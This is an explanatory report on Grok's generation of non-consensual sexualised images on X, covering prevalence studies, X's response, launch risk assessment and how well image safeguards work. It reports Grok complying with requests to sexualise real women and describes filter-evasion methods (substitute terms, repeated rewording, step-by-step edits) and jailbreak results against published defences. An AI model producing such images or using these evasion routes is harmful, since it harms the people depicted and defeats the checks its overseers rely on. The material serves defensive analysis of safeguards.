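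The study may also have missed some cases. The 200 test conversations suggest that the model missed very few, but it had flagged half of those conversations, compared with only 5 percent of the full data. The test therefore gives little information about the conversations the model did not flag. If 1 percent of them were NSII, there would be about 470 more cases, and the share would rise to 4 percent. Users or moderators may also have deleted abusive images before the researchers could analyse them. If all 1,436 conversations with missing images were NSII, which is very unlikely, adding them to the confirmed cases would give a share of 5.8 percent.

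Even after both restrictions, Grok kept making NSII in public at a fairly steady rate. On most days the share was in the low single digits, though it rose above 4 percent on several days and slightly above 6 percent on one.

The researchers used a language model to sort the successful requests into overlapping types. About 60 percent asked for more revealing clothing, 54 percent for a sexualised outfit, and 42 percent for clothing to be removed or more nudity. Users asked for a particular costume in 28 percent of requests, for added effects, props or people in 26 percent, and for a new pose or camera angle in 20 percent. Less common requests were to change the material of the clothes (15 percent), enlarge parts of the body (10 percent), alter the cut of a garment (10 percent) or change the face (5 percent). Three quarters of the conversations combined at least two types.

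Only 5 percent involved a change into swimwear. In late December, "bikini" had been one of the most prominent words in the requests Bouchaud collected, and it was the only garment X named when it announced its block. The low share suggests that the block worked fairly well against the requests it was meant to stop, while users got similar results with other edits. But Fontana and colleagues sorted only successful requests, so they cannot tell whether Grok was refusing swimwear requests or users had stopped making them.

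Most of the conversations, 86 percent, targeted one person, and 81 percent of the people targeted appeared to be women. The researchers classed 25 percent of targets as content creators, 24 percent as celebrities, 23 percent as private individuals, 6 percent as adult content creators and 5 percent as politicians, with the rest in other roles. These shares are much less reliable than the gender figures because, in a check, the model assigned the right role only 52 percent of the time, compared with 99.5 percent for apparent gender. It often confused private individuals with content creators. It is safe to conclude that many victims were not famous, but the exact proportion is uncertain.

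Confirmed cases were concentrated among repeat users, with 839 of the 19,998 people who requested images accounting for all 1,526. A further measure would be to ban users from the tool after their first case. If X had done this, and had detected each first case at once, it would have prevented 687 cases, or 45 percent, as long as nobody came back with a new account. The nine most active users averaged 34 confirmed cases each in 37 days, counting only the conversations in the sample. Nearly all of them were presumably paying subscribers and so easier to identify, but this had not deterred them, and X had apparently not stopped them.

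According to Fontana and colleagues, a smaller audit by Lefkowitz (2026) analysed 43 incidents in which users targeted someone with sexualised Grok images, and identified substitute terms that they used to avoid the safeguards. Lefkowitz argues that moving the feature behind a paywall made money from it without addressing the underlying risk. The audit shows that people evaded the filters, but not how common this was, because it did not count failed attempts.

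In June 2026, five months after the block, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) examined public creations from Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. It found depictions of celebrities and at least one politician held captive by a giant man, as well as sex acts and full nudity. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the findings, reports dozens of images and videos, some stylised and others photorealistic. Some of the material became unavailable after WIRED asked about it. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that, according to researchers, the filters added since January appeared to have reduced "undress" content. These findings are compatible, because a few dozen examples show that the filters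 miss some material but not whether they block more than before.

### Why 65 percent and 3 percent are not a before and after

The table sets out the main measurements of Grok's public output on X.

| Source | Period | What they analysed | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | About half |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images | Photorealistic sexualised images, including swimwear | 65 percent |
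| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41 percent |
| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | Images from Grok's account | People in minimal attire | Below 10 percent |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations | NSII that a user requested and Grok produced | 2.94 to 3.05 percent |

The table's figures of 65 percent and 3 percent measure different things, so they don't show how much X's restrictions reduced abuse. A photorealistic picture of an invented woman in a swimsuit counts towards the Center's 65 percent but not the 3 percent, because Fontana and colleagues looked for requests to sexualise a real person, and tried to judge from the wording whether that person was someone other than the user. The groups of users also differed, since almost everyone could use the tool in the first period and mainly subscribers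 could in the second.

How much NSII's share of Grok's images actually fell depends on how many of the Center's images would have met the narrower definition. If one in ten met it, NSII made up 6.5 percent of Grok's images during the surge, and its share then fell by about half. If nine in ten met it, NSII made up 58.5 percent, and its share fell by about 95 percent. If fewer than one in twenty met it, the share did not fall.

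A random sample of conversations from early January, if anyone saved one, could settle this using Fontana and colleagues' method. The sample would need to include the requests and original photos, which the Center did not collect. The number of NSII images on X very probably fell, whatever happened to the share, because Grok was posting far fewer images of any kind.

### X's account and its critics

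According to Tech Policy Press, xAI first responded to the episode by saying "legacy media lies", and X's safety team then joined Musk in holding users responsible. *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Musk called efforts to stop non-consensual sexual images an "excuse for censorship". xAI also described the sexualised images of minors as an "isolated" lapse and said it was urgently fixing its safeguards.

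X gave its fullest defence in November 2026, after Oregon and Virginia had sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. In a statement quoted in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), X said that the people who tried to make sexual material involving minors with Grok Imagine broke the terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". X also said that it "acted promptly" to tighten its protections when some of them succeeded.

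AI Forensics disputes that users had to get around safeguards. It found that simple, direct requests were enough on X during the surge, and argues that xAI therefore cannot say the misuse was unforeseeable. The evidence supports AI Forensics for that period. The audit by Lefkowitz and WIRED's findings from June fit X's description better, because some users were avoiding filters by then. X's statement also concerns explicit material from Grok Imagine, whereas many of the images in the January counts showed people in swimwear or underwear. The statement may accurately describe how some of the worst material was made, but not how most of the sexualised images were.

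X did not have to leave Grok's image editing on while it built and tested a new filter. On 9 January it withdrew image generation in Grok's replies from most users at once, so it could presumably have done the same for everyone, and sooner. It announced its block on revealing clothing 17 days after Grok's public apology, which may be a reasonable time to develop a filter, but by the Center's estimate each day of the surge added about 270,000 sexualised images.

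## Can a platform foresee misuse before launch, and how?

X announced its block on revealing clothing just over two weeks after the surge began. Whether it should have had the block ready at launch depends on what a careful provider could have known in December 2025.

Misuse is easiest to foresee when it has already happened with a similar tool. Without a precedent, a provider can often predict misuse from what the feature does. Other misuse becomes visible only once people start using the feature. The fairest way to judge X is to rely on sources from before the launch, because a scandal makes earlier warnings look obvious.

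### What was on record by December 2025

A platform planning a photo editor can foresee some misuse by looking at existing websites that undress people in photos, because their advertising shows what the sites expect people to pay for. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 such sites in July 2024, found through lists from non-profits and ordinary web searches. Nineteen specialised in undressing women. Half offered to place the person in a sexual act, and only half mentioned that the user should have that person's consent. For ethical reasons the researchers uploaded no photos, so they could describe what the sites advertised but not what they produced.

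People had misused a large company's general-purpose tool in a similar way. In January 2024, sexual images of Taylor Swift spread widely on X. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to 4chan and a Telegram channel, where people were using Microsoft's image generator Designer to make sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft already banned this and added protections after the report. The company could not confirm that the Swift images came from Designer, according to DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes*. Designer is a weaker precedent for Grok's button because it made pictures from written descriptions, but the case showed that users would get past a mainstream tool's safeguards.

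The closest precedent was Grok itself, which had produced the same kind of image in public replies on X more than seven months before the launch. On 6 May 2025, Maiberg (2025) reported for 404 Media that people were using Grok to undress women in photos posted on X. Newcombe explained in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* that Grok refused requests for full nudity but replied in the thread with a picture of the woman in lingerie or a bikini. Dozens of users appeared to be making such requests. Grok started to refuse them after the report, according to Digital Camera World.

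More warnings followed in August, when xAI released Grok Imagine with its "spicy" setting. *Grok generating AI nudes of Taylor Swift without being prompted, report finds* (Hawkinson, 2025) describes how a journalist at The Verge obtained nude images of Swift without mentioning nudity. RAINN, a large American organisation against sexual violence, published a response titled *Grok's 'Spicy' AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*. On 14 August, 15 organisations sent US authorities an *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (Consumer Federation of America, 2025). They had found that the spicy option did not work on real photos that users uploaded, but they predicted that lifting this limit, which xAI could do at any moment, would unleash "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

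In September, twelve current and former xAI workers told Business Insider that they regularly encountered sexually explicit material in their work, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material, Tangermann reported in Futurism. Stanford policy researcher Riana Pfefferkorn warned in Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* (2025) that a company that doesn't draw a hard line against unpleasant content would face more grey areas.

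Grok had begun to refuse such requests in May, which would have given X good reason to think it had solved the problem if it had tested those refusals again before it added the button. The earlier warnings were unusually specific about the tool and the kind of abuse, and the August letter even described a change that would make the abuse worse. That specificity matters because critics can find an earlier warning about almost any product that goes wrong, and nobody counts the warnings that came to nothing.

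### What the design made predictable, and what it did not

Even without these precedents, X could have predicted much of the abuse from the button's design. The button let users edit photos of people without their consent, and Grok then posted the result where the target's friends might see it. A stranger could therefore humiliate someone under that person's own post, a group could flood one person with edits, and a user could put a politician in an invented scene.

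This kind of reasoning predicts the type of abuse well but the amount poorly. Nothing in the design showed that Grok would post 4.4 million images in the nine days after Musk's bikini picture.

Some details of the misuse became clear only after launch. Fontana and colleagues note that earlier research had focused on dedicated undressing tools, deepfake forums and the risks of the models themselves, so researchers knew less about abuse through a generator built into a social network. X could hardly have known before launch that nine users would account for a fifth of the confirmed cases, or that some would attach a second photo showing a costume. But it could have decided in advance how to detect unexpected misuse and who would deal with it.

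### Listing who might misuse the feature

A provider can start by listing everything the feature can do. For each capability, the team asks who might use it against someone, who the target would be and what the tool would have to produce. The team then records the evidence, the likely harm and the test result that would stop the launch. Potapov recommends assessing each new capability before it ships, because capabilities can combine. For example, adding voice cloning to a text tool creates a risk of impersonation that neither had alone.

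Here is a short version for a tool that edits photos of people in public replies. The ratings and limits are only illustrations.

| Possible misuse | Reason to expect it | Likelihood | Severity | Result that stops the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger sexualises a woman's photo under her own post | Grok users did this in May 2025 | High | High | Any success in 3,000 test requests |
| A pupil sexualises a photo of a classmate | Pupils have done this with other tools | High | Very high | The request filter misses any such request while the image model is off |
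| A group floods one person's posts with degrading edits | The tool answers anyone, in public | Medium | High | The target cannot stop edits of their photos |
| A campaigner puts a politician in an invented scene | The tool can edit news photos | Medium | High near an election | Viewers cannot tell that the picture is AI-made |
| Users find a way past the filter that nobody predicted | Users got past Designer's safeguards | High | Unknown | Nobody on duty can switch the tool off within an hour |

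The last row covers misuse that appears only once people are using the feature. The team cannot test for an attack it has not thought of, but it can check that it is able to respond to one.

Some teams rank possible misuses by multiplying likelihood by severity. This can place a rare but terrible outcome below a common nuisance, so the worst outcomes should have their own limits. The list of misuses also depends on who writes it, because moderators and people who have been targets of abuse will probably think of some that the engineers who built the tool do not.

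### How much red-teaming finds

Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses before others do. The testers take a row from the table and try to produce the harmful result using anything an ordinary user would have. They record each attempt, engineers fix what failed, and the testers then repeat the old attacks along with new ones. Potapov's checklist covers attacks spread over several messages, role-play, attempts to manipulate the tool's persona, and whether the company retests its fixes before deciding to launch.

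The best evidence on what such testing misses comes from text models. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype that guarded a chatbot against questions about dangerous weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, 183 people failed to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a newer version to the public for about a week. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels of the test, and at least one of them used a universal jailbreak. The comparison isn't exact, because the newer version also refused fewer harmless questions, but it shows that a system can withstand months of private testing and then fail within days of opening to the public.

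*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences for language models. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, and against most of the defences these attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. A low failure rate in a company's own tests therefore means little if the testers used a fixed list of attacks. Image editors may be even harder to test, because testers have to vary the photos as well as the wording.

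A company can estimate how much its testers missed by using two teams that work separately. The method is called capture-recapture, and ecologists use it to count animals:

Total weaknesses ≈ (found by team A × found by team B) ÷ found by both

If team A finds 40 weaknesses, team B finds 30 and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100. Together the teams found 58, so about 42 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

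### Setting a limit before testing

Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which the child-safety organisation wrote with several AI companies, defines a safety assessment as a check against criteria set in advance. Otherwise, a company could always look at the results first and then choose a limit that the tool passes.

Statistics can help set the limit. If a tool refuses all of n harmful test requests, its true failure rate is probably below 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. For the 3,000 requests in the table, this gives an upper limit of 0.1 percent. At that rate, a feature that receives 30,000 harmful requests a day could produce up to 30 harmful pictures a day. The calculation assumes that real users make the same kinds of requests as the testers, but users who keep changing their methods will succeed more often.

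### Trials with a small group

In a trial release, the platform opens the feature to a limited group and watches how they use it. This can reveal misuse that the testers did not imagine. Data that became available only after Grok's launch give an idea of how large a trial would need to be.

In the conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected, 839 of the 19,998 people who requested images (4.2 percent) had at least one confirmed case of NSII. If X had picked 100 such users at random and followed them for equally long, the chance of including at least one user with a confirmed case would have been about 99 percent (1 − 0.958^100). Sexualised images of children were rarer, at 101 in the 20,000 images that the Center for Countering Digital Hate examined. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing one, a reviewer would have needed to look at about 600 images, roughly the number Grok posted every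 two minutes during the surge.

A real trial would be less informative than these figures suggest. People may behave better when they know that a company is watching, and employees or invited testers are not much like ordinary users of X. A trial can also harm people who are not taking part. The platform can reduce that risk by keeping results private and accepting only photos of volunteers, but it then learns less about how users would treat strangers.

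A trial is useful only if a bad result can stop the wider release. According to the Consumer Federation of America, xAI launched Grok Imagine's video tool for some paying users on 4 August 2025 and made it free for everyone on 7 August. The Verge published its test of the tool on the second day, so the smaller release had revealed the problem before xAI expanded access.

### Snapchat's My AI

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, released its chatbot My AI in two stages, to paying subscribers in February 2023 and to all users in April. In March, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, told My AI that he was 15, and it advised him on hiding the smell of alcohol and cannabis at a party. Snap then made the chatbot take users' ages into account before releasing it to everyone.

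Snap had also written a risk assessment before launch. In October 2023, the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, provisionally found that the assessment did not adequately consider the privacy risks, particularly for users aged 13 to 17. The regulator issued a preliminary enforcement notice, which could have led to an order to stop processing data for My AI in the UK. Snap then carried out a more thorough assessment, which satisfied the regulator, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty.

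The regulator's case concerned personal data, not users who attack other people, so it is only a partial parallel to Grok. But it shows that a company can complete the paperwork and still overlook an obvious group of users. Snapchat was popular with teenagers, so Snap needed no new research to know that they would talk to the chatbot. The notice came more than five months after My AI had reached everyone, so the regulator's scrutiny did not protect users during that time.

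### Reviewing a feature when it changes

A risk assessment can become outdated even if the model stays the same. xAI changed who could misuse Grok Imagine's video tool by making it free. The button on X then put photo editing next to other people's pictures. Either change would be a reason to review the risk table again and repeat the tests.

In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which Senator Hickenlooper's office published in July, before the launch, US lawmakers asked what safety testing xAI completes before it updates Grok. They also asked whether xAI had followed a different process for an update on 14 May 2025, after which Grok engaged in Holocaust denial.

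### Why companies cannot simply test for CSAM

The most serious misuse is the hardest to test for. A tester who asks a tool for a sexual image of an adult can look at the result, delete it and report the flaw. But if the tool produces CSAM, the tester may have committed a crime by making it, whatever the purpose of the test.

Companies can work around part of the problem. Potapov advises them to involve lawyers before testing begins and to design exercises that do not intentionally prompt for, produce or handle CSAM. They can switch off the image model and check only whether the filter refuses a request. They can also test related abilities separately. Thorn explains that some models can combine adult sexual content with ordinary depictions of children, even if the training data contained no CSAM, so a model that can produce both is a warning sign. But these indirect tests cannot measure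 how often the complete system would fail.

The UK has passed a law to allow direct testing. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on 29 April 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). It lets the Secretary of State permit organisations to possess image generators that can make CSAM, for purposes such as testing what a model can do, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. Ministers named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers when they announced the plan in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

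The power protects testers only after ministers have made regulations and authorised particular testers. Until then, a company remains exposed to the ordinary criminal law. In a policy paper on these powers, the UK government considered making it an offence, punishable by a fine, for an authorised tester to break the safety conditions.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted for producing CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026. There is a defence for people who act to prevent or investigate crime. A company might argue that this defence covers its tests, but it would have to prove that in court after being charged.

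Authorised testing will also be voluntary. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the plan but said testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. The argument for starting with a voluntary scheme is that few organisations can yet handle such material safely, but the companies least interested in safety are the least likely to apply.

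The United States has no federal protection for companies or researchers who test models for CSAM, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The article discusses a safe harbour, a legal guarantee that authorities will not punish testers who follow set rules. A bill described in congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) would protect developers from some civil claims if they follow a federal framework for removing CSAM from training data. Removing that data could make models safer, but the bill would not protect a tester who tries to make a finished model produce CSAM.

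X could still have tested Grok's button before launch. Most of the images in the January counts showed adults, and X could have legally tested edits of adults with volunteers.

### Who can delay a launch

Testing has little effect if nobody who sees the results can stop the launch. A product manager usually has a deadline, while the safety team can often only advise. Before testing begins, a company can name one person who may halt the launch and require anyone who overrules that person to give written reasons.

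Most of what is known about xAI's internal decisions became public after the launch. In February 2026, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in The Washington Post article *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. Their sources included former employees, some of them anonymous. The team dealt with major harms such as cyberweapons, and X had its own safety teams, so the number should be read with some care. But a team that small could hardly have tested every new feature.

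X's staff repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to two of the newspaper's sources. They also struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact. In early December, three of the few senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving. One worker on the image generator estimated that Grok had complied with about 90 percent of the undressing requests the worker saw from spring 2025 onwards. If that estimate is roughly right, the refusals that journalists saw in May did not last, and people inside xAI could have known this.

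Musk, however, had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" on Grok, according to a source with knowledge of xAI in a CNN report republished by the local station KEYT. Siddiqui and colleagues report that he also promoted a new measure of success, the number of seconds users spent talking to the chatbot. A safety team would then have to argue against both the owner's stated views and the company's main target. The formal process offered little help either. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reviewed three annual risk reports from X and found that none of them assessed Grok.

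Musk, xAI and X did not respond to The Washington Post's requests for comment. In a later letter to Senator Grassley, xAI (2026) wrote that it has "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and that it sent more than 135,000 reports to the US clearing house for such material in 2025. These reports show that xAI detects some abuse after it happens, but they don't show how much it tests before a launch. Since the scandal, xAI has tried to recruit more safety staff, including someone to build models that detect abuse and threats to children.

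## Which safeguards stop harmful content from being generated, and how well do they work?

Developers can use several safeguards to prevent harmful pictures, including abuse detectors like those xAI has been recruiting people to build. Some safeguards are applied during training, before the feature has any users. The rest run when someone requests a picture, and check the words, the uploaded photo, the result and sometimes the whole conversation. All of these safeguards miss some harmful content and block some harmless content, and on a large platform even a small error rate affects thousands of people a day.

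### What a 95 percent filter does

The hypothetical feature from earlier receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 30,000 are harmful. Suppose a classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 harmful requests | 28,500 | 1,500 |
| 970,000 harmless requests | 19,400 | 950,600 |

The filter blocks most harmful requests, but about two in five of the requests it blocks are harmless, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 32 to 1. If only 0.3 percent of requests were harmful, seven in eight blocked requests would be harmless. A platform that suspended people after a single block would punish many innocent users. It would do better to refuse the request and look for repeated attempts before acting against the account.

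### Cleaning the training data

Image models have difficulty generating things that were absent from their training data, so developers search that data for harmful images and remove any they find. A model can still combine what it learns from separate images, so Thorn recommended in 2024 that developers of open-source models also keep images of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content.

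Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested the effect of trying to remove all images of children from training data. They compared more than 20 automated methods for detecting children in captioned images. The best detected 94 percent of the images with children, which would leave millions in the largest datasets. They then trained models on filtered and unfiltered data and asked people to judge the results. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a harmless substitute for child sexual abuse material, a child wearing glasses, which also requires a model to combine two concepts.

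They measured protection by the number of attempts an abuser would need. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, then:

Chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Filtering made the picture harder to get, but 12 attempts at most were still enough to get it with high probability. If "high" means 95 percent, about 22 percent of single attempts succeeded. The children in these pictures looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models, which offers some protection. But further training on 1,000 pictures of children removed most of this benefit, and further training could restore a model's ability to produce the picture even after perfect filtering. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, while users of a built-in feature normally cannot. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering offers limited protection for a platform that keeps its model on its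 own servers.

Filtering also made the models worse at harmless tasks, such as drawing playgrounds, or drawing young women when the prompt asked for a woman or a mother. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which developers removed all people from the data, and the resulting model could not draw people. That would prevent NSII but make a photo editor useless for most holiday pictures. The 2025 study used small models with an older design, so its exact numbers may not apply to the models platforms use now.

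Data cleaning probably helps less when the victim is an adult. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 excluded the images rated most explicit from its training data, but other researchers later showed that it could still produce sexual content. Much of the abuse on X involved swimsuits, costumes and suggestive poses, which are common in ordinary photos, so it did not require a model that could draw nudity. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* says that filtering the data by itself "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms."

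### Changing how the model responds

Developers can also change a model after its main training to weaken its ability to generate a particular kind of content. SafeGen, a 2024 method cited by Fontana and colleagues, does this for sexually explicit images. It would presumably do little to prevent non-explicit images, such as a picture of a colleague in a leotard.

Another method trains the model to answer a harmful request with a harmless picture. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports tests of the tool's "thinking" mode, which had this training, and its instant mode, which did not. OpenAI gave both modes prompts designed to produce forbidden images and used an automated grader to judge the results.

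| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0 percent) | 464 (6.7 percent) |
| Share of those that the filters caught | 96.1 percent | 87.5 percent |
| Bad images that escaped | 27 (0.9 percent of all images) | 58 (0.8 percent of all images) |

The model in thinking mode drew far fewer bad images, yet almost the same share would have reached the user, probably because the training mostly eliminated blatant images that the filters would have caught anyway and left the difficult ones. The training is still worth having because it gives some protection if a filter fails. But a developer can't assume that an improvement at one stage improves the whole system by as much.

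### The system prompt

The system prompt is the easiest safeguard to change, which makes it useful in an emergency. A provider can add a rule against sexualising real people within minutes, without retraining the model.

However, the same model processes both the system prompt and the user's request, and it may misinterpret the prompt or give the user's words more weight. A system prompt also doesn't stop an innocent-looking request from producing a harmful picture. OpenAI's figures don't separate the effect of the system prompt from that of training, so it is hard to tell how much a good prompt helps.

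The closest measurement is in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). It compares the image tool's filters alone with the same filters plus the chatbot's own refusals, which OpenAI attributes to training.

| Test set | Safe results: filters alone, then with refusals | Harmless requests allowed: filters alone, then with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks written by outside testers | 95.5, then 97.1 percent | 94.1, then 85.6 percent |
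| Attacks generated by software | 96.9, then 97.5 percent | 89.9, then 83.0 percent |
| Prompts based on real-world use | 92.9, then 93.2 percent | 99.6, then 99.3 percent |

In the outside testers' set, refusals cut unsafe results by about a third but more than doubled the share of harmless requests the system rejected. The harmless requests in that set probably resemble harmful ones, so the two are easy to confuse. In the set based on real use, refusals had little effect on either measure.

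If the real-use figures held for the invented feature, chatbot refusals would prevent 90 harmful pictures a day and block another 2,910 harmless requests, or about 32 for each harmful picture. Blocking that many may be worthwhile to prevent pictures that could ruin someone's life, but much less so for minor rule-breaking. The differences of 0.3 percentage points could also be noise.

### Checking the words

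A text filter checks a user's request before the platform pays to generate an image. The simplest version is a blocklist of words, which is fast and cheap but cannot distinguish a sexual request from a question about breast cancer. A language model that processes the whole request handles such cases better but costs more per request.

In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 in instant mode, the text filter alone would have stopped 77.2 percent of the images that broke the rules. The rest came from requests that the filter classified as acceptable. Testers of OpenAI's first video tool, Sora, found that some innocent-sounding settings in requests weakened its safeguards against sexual content until OpenAI added more protections.

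A text filter also needs a clear rule. Google advises developers to define their policies in detail, with examples of exceptions, because vague policies lead to mislabelled training data and disagreement among evaluators. The gaps in X's January block illustrate the problem. Examples are easy to label under a rule against bikinis, but the rule leaves out leotards. A rule against sexualising real people covers the actual harm but requires many more judgement calls.

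### Checking the uploaded photo

An image-editing tool should check the uploaded photo as well as the text prompt. Hash matching can find known CSAM, but for an ordinary photo the platform needs to determine whether it shows a real person and whether that person might be a child.

When OpenAI launched its 2025 image tool, it did not allow edits to realistic photos of children. To enforce this, it built a classifier that sorts photos into those with no realistic person, those with a realistic adult and those with a realistic child. Photos showing both an adult and a child should go in the child category. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97 percent of the children, and 80 percent of its "child" labels were correct. It recognised only 78 percent of the adults, partly because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, so young-looking adults would sometimes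 be unable to edit their own photos.

OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) gives fuller counts for an earlier classifier. The classifier missed 34 of 1,589 realistic images of children (2.1 percent) and wrongly flagged 36 of 1,370 realistic images of adults (2.6 percent). Most of its false alarms were images of fictitious children, such as cartoons, which OpenAI meant to allow if they were not sexual. It flagged 323 of 1,050 of these.

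The effect of these errors depends on how many of the uploaded photos show children. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 photos of real people and 5 percent of them show children. At these error rates, the classifier would flag 4,893 of the children, miss 107 and wrongly flag about 2,500 adults, so about a third of the flagged photos would show adults. OpenAI also warns that age-prediction models can underestimate the age of people from certain racial groups, so adults in those groups may be wrongly flagged more often.

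A photo check can narrow down which requests need more care, but it can't establish consent, and a system that has one may still not use the photo when it decides whether to allow a request. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) introduces EditSafetyBench, a test that pairs safe and unsafe images with three kinds of editing request across 11 categories of risk. In the four systems tested, decisions depended more on the text than on the image. The test used only nine prompts and recorded whether a system allowed a request, without judging the finished picture. It also addresses only part of the problem on X, where the original photo was often ordinary and the harm came from how someone edited it. OpenAI's newest image tool has a joint check of photo and request that is designed for such cases.

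### Checking the finished picture

An output filter examines content before the user receives it, so it can catch a harmful picture that came from an innocent-looking request. In instant mode, the image filter for Images 2.0 caught 87.3 percent of the images that broke the rules, ten percentage points more than the text filter. Output filtering costs more because the platform has already paid to generate the picture and then needs another model to inspect it, and the user also has to wait.

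Output filters are good at recognising nudity but much worse at recognising a lack of consent, because without the original photo they can't distinguish a woman's own holiday picture from an office portrait that someone has altered to look like one.

In September 2026, OpenAI published results for the full set of safeguards in ChatGPT Images 2.5. With the main model, 1.09 percent of the test prompts designed to produce forbidden images led to an unsafe image that the user would have seen. For sexual content, the share was 0.52 percent, compared with 2.07 percent for Images 2.0.

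That apparently large improvement rests on very few images. The published percentages fit a test of 193 sexual prompts, with one unsafe image from the new model and four from the old one. With one failure in 193, the true failure rate could plausibly be almost 3 percent. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe images was statistically significant. It also gives no false-positive rate for the new version, so readers can't tell how many harmless requests the safeguards block.

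Protection against sexual images depends unusually heavily on filters. They blocked 89 percent of sexual prompts, and only 10 percent of sexual prompts resulted in a safe picture, compared with 90 percent of political prompts. A platform that ran the same model with weaker filters would therefore lose most of its protection against sexual images.

### What a second filter adds

If the invented feature had a second filter as good as the first, and the two made mistakes independently, the second would catch 95 percent of the 1,500 harmful requests that the first let through, leaving 75. It would also wrongly block 2 percent of the harmless requests that the first let through.

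| | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 1,500 | 19,400 |
| Two filters with independent errors | 75 | 38,412 |
| Two filters with identical errors | 1,500 | 19,400 |

Real pairs of filters fall between the last two rows. For Images 2.0 in instant mode, the image filter missed 12.7 percent of the bad images and the text filter missed 22.8 percent. If their errors were independent, 2.9 percent of the bad images, or about 20 of 685, would get past both filters. The actual number was 27, or 3.9 percent. In thinking mode, the prediction assuming independence was much closer, at 56 images compared with an actual 58.

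So assuming that the filters fail independently was a reasonable approximation in this test, but a platform should not rely on it. Filters often learn from similar examples and apply the same written policy, so a case that the policy doesn't cover can get past all of them. Borderline images are also difficult for any filter. Most importantly, OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts, whereas a user who keeps changing a request may find a weakness that all the filters share.

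A user can raise the odds of getting past a safeguard just by rewording the request and trying again. If each new version has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, someone who tries 12 versions has a 46 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure may be lower because similar versions are likely to fail for the same reason, but it could be higher if the user learns from each refusal. Limiting repeated attempts after a refusal adds protection that another filter on single requests would not.

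### How small edits add up

Abusers can also create a harmful picture in steps. For example, a filter might score how sexual a picture is from 0 to 10 and block any edit that raises the score by 3 or more. Someone could start with an ordinary photo that scores 1, make three edits that each add 2, and reach a score of 7 without triggering the filter.

The platform could also limit the finished picture's score. If it blocks everything above 7, this picture still passes, but a limit of 4 would also block many people's own beach photos. The total change from 1 to 7 identifies the abuse, so the filter has to compare the newest picture with the original photo, not just with the previous version.

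Testers saw this happen with the first Sora before its release. They took the most worrying video they had generated and changed it further until they got forbidden content that they could not get from a single prompt. Three quarters of the NSII conversations on X combined several types of edit, although some users may have asked for all of them at once.

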